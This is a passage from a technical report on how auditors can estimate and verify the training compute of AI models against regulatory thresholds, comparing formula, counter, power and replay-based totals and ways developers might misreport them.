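This is a tenth of the published estimate. It is below the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models, while the published estimate is well above it. The Commission uses Model H as one of eight examples to justify that threshold.

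The assumed utilization is the first thing to check. It would have to be about 5% for the two methods to agree. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how it fills gaps in its database of AI models, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs. Even 30% would give 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Model H, six times the formula estimate. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware-based estimates usually require a guess about utilization.

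According to the model card, Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3.21 billion parameters, took 460,000 GPU hours to train. It is 2.6 times as large as the 1B model but took only 24% more time. If both models used 9 trillion tokens, each additional billion parameters added about 45,000 hours, which corresponds to a normal utilization of 33%. Extending that line to zero parameters gives about 314,000 hours. A line can be drawn through any two points, so this proves little, but it suggests that most of the GPU time went to something that took about the same time for both models.

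Distillation is a plausible explanation. Meta trained both models to match the logits (the scores for each possible next token) of its larger 8B and 70B models. Running those two models on all 9 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The card lists 86,000 hours separately for generating logits, enough for at most 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP at the H100's peak rate. Either the larger models processed only part of the data, or some of their work is counted in the training hours. The chips may also have been idle much of the time, waiting for data. The card doesn't contain enough information to decide between these explanations.

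The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold applies to cumulative compute, which neither estimate fully covers. Meta made the small models by pruning a larger trained model (removing some of its parameters), and the Commission also counts the compute used to train that larger model. If the larger model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training would add 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than either estimate for Model H.

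The two totals agree more closely in an example from the consultation draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). For a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.98 × 10²² FLOP. The hardware-based method gives 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, using 35,000 A100 hours and the 56% utilization in the model's documentation.

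The difference is only 7%, but if the developer calculated the 56% from a formula, the two totals aren't fully independent, which would partly explain why they agree. The final annex leaves this model out and doesn't apply both methods to any of its eight examples.

### A procedure for reconciling the totals

The cases above suggest a procedure for an auditor who has both totals.

1. Compare totals in FLOP for the same chips and the same period, because utilization figures can hide different definitions of time. For TPU runs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the operations by only the time in which operations with a recorded count were running. Multiplying that rate by the length of the whole run would treat waiting time as work. The operation counts in these traces also cover all chips together, so the auditor must not multiply them by the number of chips again.

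2. Recalculate the formula estimate layer by layer from the model's configuration, and try the method on a known case first. The developers of *ForgeTrain* (2026), a project that uses AI to write training software, did this instead of relying on the operation counts from their training programs. Their formula reproduced an earlier count of 3.207 billion FLOP per token exactly, and they then applied it to models on Huawei's Ascend chips. This catches mistakes in the arithmetic, but not an omission that both counts share.

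3. Test the counters with a large matrix product of known size, on a few of the chips from the run. A wrong peak rate, clock speed or number format should show up immediately.

4. Profile at least one training step for each executable. Repeated forward kernels reveal recomputation, and dividing the profiler's operation count by the count from the matrix shapes gives the padding. Prashanthi and colleagues profiled 20 batches of each model to reduce the influence of the first few, which is a sensible precaution.

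5. Use the execution log to find lost steps, evaluation and any other work that the formula leaves out.

6. Apply these corrections to the formula estimate and compare the result with the counter total. Each correction needs its own evidence. It would be easy to "explain" the mixture-of-experts job above by assuming full recomputation and 4% padding, but a correction chosen to close the gap can't also be evidence of what caused it.

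7. Repeat the comparison for each day or each job. As the 608 training jobs show, two averages can match while the individual figures are far apart.

No standard specifies how large the unexplained remainder may be. Given the errors in NVIDIA's controlled tests, a remainder of up to about 3% of the total seems reasonable for a large dense model, and anything above 5% is worth investigating.

### The ledger for the invented run

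The table applies the corrections to the invented run. Its developer used full recomputation, a profile of one step showed 3% padding, and the step log showed that 5% of the work was lost in crashes.

| Item | Correction | Operations added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula estimate, including attention | – | – | 8.14 × 10²⁴ | Model configuration and token log |
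| Full activation recomputation | × 4/3 | 2.71 × 10²⁴ | 1.09 × 10²⁵ | Training settings and kernel profile |
| Padding | × 1.03 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.12 × 10²⁵ | Kernel profile |
| Work lost in crashes | ÷ 0.95 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.18 × 10²⁵ | Step log |
| Counter total, for comparison | – | – | 1.18 × 10²⁵ | DCGM readings |

The order of the corrections matters for interpreting the operations each one adds. The padding correction comes after the one for recomputation because the chips also pad the recomputed products. The last correction is a division because the lost work is 5% of everything the chips executed, not 5% of the work that was kept.

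The totals match to within 0.1% only because the example is invented. A real ledger would have more lines. For example, an efficient attention kernel that recalculates its scores during the backward pass would add about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.8% of the counter total.

The counter total is 45% above the formula estimate. The formula estimate is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and the counter total is above it only because it includes recomputation. With padding and lost work but no recomputation, the total would be 8.8 × 10²⁴. The developer may leave recomputation out, so an auditor needs good evidence that it took place. If the kernel profile showed no recomputation, about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations would be unexplained, enough to train the same model on another 6 trillion tokens, even with the same rates of padding and lost work.

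## Which total is harder to falsify

The ledger for the hypothetical run relies on the developer's own records. If the developer wanted the run to look smaller, the formula estimate would be easier to falsify, because a single false token count would be enough. Hardware counters record matrix work regardless of what the developer reports. On current chips, however, the readings are not cryptographically signed and pass through software that the machines' operator controls, so the operator could alter them.

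### Who might misreport, and in which direction

A legal threshold gives the developer a reason to report a lower total. The counter total for the invented run is 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so removing just 16% would bring it below the EU threshold. A check therefore has to be fairly precise to be useful near a threshold.

The developer could also overstate the work it is allowed to leave out. Subtracting recomputation brings the invented run's counter total below 10²⁵, so a false claim about recomputation would be as useful to the developer as a false count. A developer that wants to impress investors has the opposite incentive and may prefer to report a large run or high utilization, so figures from a press release are a poor check on figures from a legal filing.

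An independent cloud company is a better source for the number of chips and the hours of use. It wants payment for every GPU hour, and its customer doesn't want to pay for unused hours, so neither can easily change the bill alone. Erben and colleagues note that compute providers could verify usage without seeing proprietary information. This protection disappears if the developer owns the data centre, or if the operator is a government that wants to conceal the run.

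The chip vendor designs the counters, writes the firmware and publishes the peak rates. It could benefit commercially from overstated totals, which would make its chips look efficient, or from understated totals, which would help its customers avoid restrictions. Parties to an international agreement may not want to depend on a single company with these interests, even though the interests aren't evidence of misreporting.

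### What an auditor has to trust

| Total | What the auditor must trust | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Formula estimate | Model dimensions and token count | Dimensions, using the trained parameters |
| Compiler estimate | The declared program, the costs entered for custom kernels, and the execution log | The cost of the declared program, by compiling it again |
| Counter total | The chip, firmware, driver and reporting software, plus the number format and job labels | Accuracy on a matrix product of known size |

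The token count is the easiest formula input to falsify. An auditor with access to the trained parameters can read the width and number of layers from their shapes, but the parameter file is the same size whether the model was trained on 12 trillion tokens or 18 trillion. Declaring 12 trillion instead of 18 trillion for the invented run would reduce the formula estimate from 8.14 × 10²⁴ to 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

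An outside estimate gives only a rough check on this. At their BF16 peak, 16,384 H100s could do 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 20 days, which is a firm upper limit if the auditor has verified the number of chips, the dates and the format. At the 30–50% utilization that Epoch AI gives as typical, they would do between 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. The false token count would imply an MFU of 19%, which is low enough to question, but Beam's developers reported an average of 18% over all executed steps.

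An auditor can check a compiler's estimate of the operations per execution by recompiling the declared program. Recompiling doesn't show whether the chips ran that program, or how many times. A hash in the execution log identifies the program's text, but the developer's own software writes the log. The estimate may also include figures entered by hand for custom kernels.

### How far to trust the counters

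Counters have an advantage over both calculated totals because they measure the chip's activity, which includes steps the developer leaves out of a log and operations with no formula in PyTorch. A matrix product keeps the matrix units busy whether the developer calls it training, evaluation or maintenance.

To reach the auditor, the reading must still pass from the register through the chip's firmware and the driver to a monitoring program, which usually writes it to a file on the operator's machines. The firmware is relatively well protected, because the chip accepts only versions signed by NVIDIA. The later stages are more exposed to tampering. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a help page about access to the counters, explains that the machine's administrator decides who can read them.

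Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with privileged access to the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even an H100 has no built-in sealed log.

With one reading every 30 seconds, the hypothetical run would produce about 944 million readings. Their number alone offers little protection against falsification if they all pass through the same software. The readings are more useful if the auditor can compare them with records that someone else holds, such as the cloud company's power measurements.

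Totals from counters also depend on some declarations. Declaring BF16 for a run in FP8 would halve the total. If the operator labels a training job as a hardware test, the counters are correct but the total for the model is too low.

Hardware counters are harder to falsify at the source, but that advantage may be lost by the time the auditor receives a file. The readings are substantially better evidence than a formula if the auditor or an independent cloud company collects them. If the developer collects them, the auditor still has to rely on the developer's records, although false readings are harder to make consistent with everything else.

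### Confidential computing hides the counters

Modern NVIDIA chips can already use a built-in key to sign a statement of their identity and firmware version, which an outsider can check. This process, called attestation, is part of confidential computing, in which the chip also encrypts the data it exchanges with the rest of the machine. A natural extension would be for the chip to sign its counter readings in the same way.

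NVIDIA does nearly the opposite. Its full confidential mode disables the performance counters because they could reveal what a customer is computing, according to the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). A separate development mode keeps the encryption and makes the counters readable, but a GPU started in that mode is clearly identifiable and fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's 2024 release notes for the Hopper generation.

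An auditor therefore can't have both a normal attestation and readable counters. The white paper doesn't mention DCGM, the fleet monitor. But DCGM's matrix-unit readings use the same counters as the detailed profilers, so they are probably unavailable too. An auditor should test this on the installed driver before relying on either.

The conflict arises because confidential computing protects a customer's code and data from the data-centre operator, whereas an auditor wants to learn something about the customer's work. A signed total for a whole day would reveal far less than detailed readings, so the two aims may be compatible. NVIDIA would have to build that feature, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say the current mode's protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

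A useful signed record would include the chip's identity, the time, the number format and a sequence number that exposes gaps. The auditor would also need an inventory of the chips, because a valid signature from one chip is not evidence about another chip that sent nothing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the tamper-resistant reading paths and attested monitoring firmware needed for such records did not exist as of November 2026.

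### A separate processor that keeps the count

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding an open, auditable processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering. Their preferred design puts the processor in the network card, where it can monitor all data that the chip exchanges with other machines.

Each processor sets its chip's operation count to zero when the chip is switched on. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of every chip that contributed to the data, with their counts. The receiving chip's processor adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for those already on it.

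Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. With separate entries, A's list has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which total 3,000. At 28 bytes per chip, the list for the invented run would take only about 460 kilobytes.

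Following the data in this way deals with the main weakness of counters, because the count includes work on any chip whose output reached the model, whatever label the operator gave that work. Data from outside the cluster could contain the results of earlier computing, so the processor would also record the data's size and a hash for a later check.

The count wouldn't exactly match the European Commission's total, because it would include recomputation and might miss work whose results a chip never sends, such as rejected synthetic data. The scheme also assumes that each processor already has a correct count for its own chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking that count from performance counters, kernel code or power use, each of which has the problems described above.

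A more ambitious version would count operations from a declared compute graph. The developer's software would declare each operation as the chip performs it, and the processor would recompute a random sample of the results. For this, Petrie and Aarne want a processor about as fast as one of the 192 multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip, so it could repeat at most about 0.5% of the work.

They estimate that each chip would run ten kernels per second and produce 10 kilobytes of declarations. That looks far too low for a large training run. At an OFU of 42%, each chip in the invented run does the equivalent of about 380 matrix products per second, at 1.1 trillion FLOP each. Many of the declarations would be repetitive and easy to compress, but the log could still be much larger than they expect.

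The development budget is $10–100 million. The separate parts are estimated to take roughly 40–80 person-years in total, which includes only basic automatic checks and excludes integration. Petrie and Aarne hoped for deployment by 2027, but they describe a design and a research plan. They estimate that if chip makers built the processor into new chips instead, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the older ones in frontier development.

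### Repeating a sample of the steps

An auditor can also test the developer's log by rerunning some of the training steps. The developer first commits to its data and saved parameters by handing over hashes of them. The auditor then picks steps at random, repeats them and compares the results.

If a share f of the steps is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false step is

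1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the steps are false, an auditor who repeats 59 steps chosen at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one false step. The auditor would need to repeat 299 steps for the same chance if only 1% are false. In the hypothetical run, repeating 59 steps on 64 H100s would take about six and a half hours at the original efficiency.

The check takes this little computation only if the developer saved the full training state before every sampled step. If the developer saved checkpoints every 18 minutes, the auditor would have to replay about 350 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen step. Checking the 59 samples would then take about 2% as much computation as the whole run. Saving more often reduces the computation but takes more storage, since each checkpoint needs 140 gigabytes for the invented model's parameters alone.

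Comparing the results is harder than it sounds, because chips round numbers differently. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with four products:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. An A100 gives 0.0020, but an L40S gives 0 because it loses the small terms next to the large ones. Over a long run, such differences can lead to different parameters even when nobody has done anything wrong.

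*Hawkeye* solves this for individual matrix products. Badash and colleagues worked out how the matrix units on three generations of NVIDIA chips round and add numbers, then reproduced the process on an ordinary CPU. The CPU's results matched the GPU's to the last bit in every test, including products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The auditor only needs to know which GPU did the work, and the developer doesn't have to slow down training. A complete training step also includes other kernels and communication between chips, and the order of additions in those has to be reproducible too.

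Checking a sample of generated text also takes little computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that checking 50 random batches a day would take about 0.001% of the daily computation of a service the size of OpenRouter, which gives users access to many models. With ten times as many batches and much longer texts, it would take 0.16%. An auditor could use the same approach to check a developer's log of synthetic data.

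Repeating a training step shows that the declared work produces the declared result, but not that the chips did nothing else. This limitation matters more when the incentive is to underreport. The evidence is stronger if the samples cover a complete chain from random starting parameters to the finished model, because missing steps would break the chain. Even then, the chain could leave out work that went into the training data or discarded branches.

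### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

To repeat training steps, an auditor normally needs access to the model and its data, which developers guard closely. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer convince an auditor that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs.

Existing proof systems are far too slow for this. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that their overhead is about 500,000 times the computation of the training itself. At that rate, a proof for the invented 20-day run would take about 27,000 years on the same machines. These systems also replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point approximations, so they don't prove the calculation the GPU performed.

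Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a random sample of training steps. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the data and the starting parameters. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device that the auditor trusts records hashes of the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks a step, and the developer runs it again and proves that the result matches all the hashes.

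The estimated overhead is 2–10% of the training cost, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the GPUs give exactly the same result each time, which added 1.6–8.2% to the running time in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The estimate doesn't include the cost of producing the proofs.

The paper estimates that a proof of concept will take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and lists 13 unsolved problems. The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, so it would suit the main part of the invented run, but not a mixture-of-experts model or the reinforcement learning that often follows pretraining. It also can't observe traffic between GPUs in the same server.

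### Timing tests

Monfared and colleagues developed tests that don't need the vendor's counters. An outside computer sends the GPU a task with fresh random inputs and measures how long it takes to answer. One task is a series of matrix products designed to occupy the matrix units.

If the auditor sent 1,000 of the 1.1-trillion-FLOP products to an idle H100, the chip would need at least 1.1 seconds. If other work took up half its capacity, the answer would take about twice as long. Averaging over many rounds reduces the effect of network delays. Other tasks in the paper test the GPU's memory and its speed on calculations that must run in sequence.

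The tests can help check a claim that a chip is idle or available, but they don't produce a total. Constant testing is unattractive because it takes power and computing time away from the developer's work. The researchers have tried the tests on real GPUs, including alongside language models, and describe the results as indicators of use rather than proof.

### Estimating the total from power

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter's readings could be used to estimate the total without relying on the program or the counters. *FLOP Around and Find Out* (2026) tests this on two V100 GPUs from 2017. The project ran 88 small training configurations, calibrated an estimator on two thirds of them and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits.

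A simple formula using power, memory activity and traffic between the GPUs had a median error of 15.1%. Using power alone reduced it to 12.9%, and a small neural network using all three signals reduced it to 10.4%. That is a good result for such simple measurements, although half of the errors were larger.

An operator that wants to hide work can try to mislead such an estimator. Under the strongest adversarial test, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP appear to be at the EU threshold. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks, so an independent team might find larger errors.

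The estimator also depends on other software. The totals treated as correct for calibration came from PyTorch's FlopCounterMode, so the estimates would also omit any operation that the counter systematically missed. The power readings came from NVIDIA's own software and were assumed in the tests to be unaltered. An external meter would remove the dependence on NVIDIA's software but not on FlopCounterMode.

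Even a perfect energy meter could miss undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much energy an A100 uses per operation and found that it varied by a factor of two within a single 16-bit format. From this they calculated how much undeclared work could fit within a plausible energy reading. They demonstrated undeclared work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity, and the theoretical upper bound is 116%. The bound can exceed 100% because capacity is defined for the declared format, and the chip is faster in others.

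The bound falls to 34% if, besides reading the meter, the auditor can repeat the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed. It falls to 5.9% with further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power. There is no deployable way to observe the clock independently yet, so these lower figures are a target for research. The calculation also covers only one chip, not a data centre.

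Electrical measurements may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached an external current probe to an H200 and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work. In a day of recordings, the detector found all 188 periods of training hidden among other work, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

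A probe like this could help check job labels, which counters can't do. But the test used one GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters, and the detector can fail without warning if the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or corrupt.

### Why two independent totals are better

If the developer of the invented run declared only three quarters of its tokens, the formula estimate would fall to 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Corrections for recomputation, padding and lost work would raise it to 8.8 × 10²⁴, but the counters would still give 1.18 × 10²⁵. The developer would have to explain the other 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. It could claim more recomputation or more crashes, but the kernel profile and step log would have to support the claim.

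A gap like this gives the auditor a specific amount of computation to look for, which neither total would have shown alone. The gap doesn't prove dishonesty, since Pedersen and colleagues traced the large gaps they investigated to formula errors in NVIDIA's training software.

Agreement between the two totals is useful only to the extent that they come from separate sources. A developer that supplies the token count, the execution log and the counter file can make all three match, so a match adds almost no evidence that the totals are correct.

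A formula estimate that the auditor has tested by repeating randomly chosen training steps depends on the data and the trained parameters. Readings that a cloud company collects depend on the chips and the company's own software. To understate both totals by the same amount, the developer would need a false training history that passes the auditor's test, and either the cloud company's help or control of its readings. An honest mistake is also unlikely to affect both totals equally, because leaving a layer out of the formula doesn't change the counter readings, and a wrong clock speed doesn't affect the formula estimate. If the two totals agree after separately documented corrections, each is therefore independent evidence for the other.
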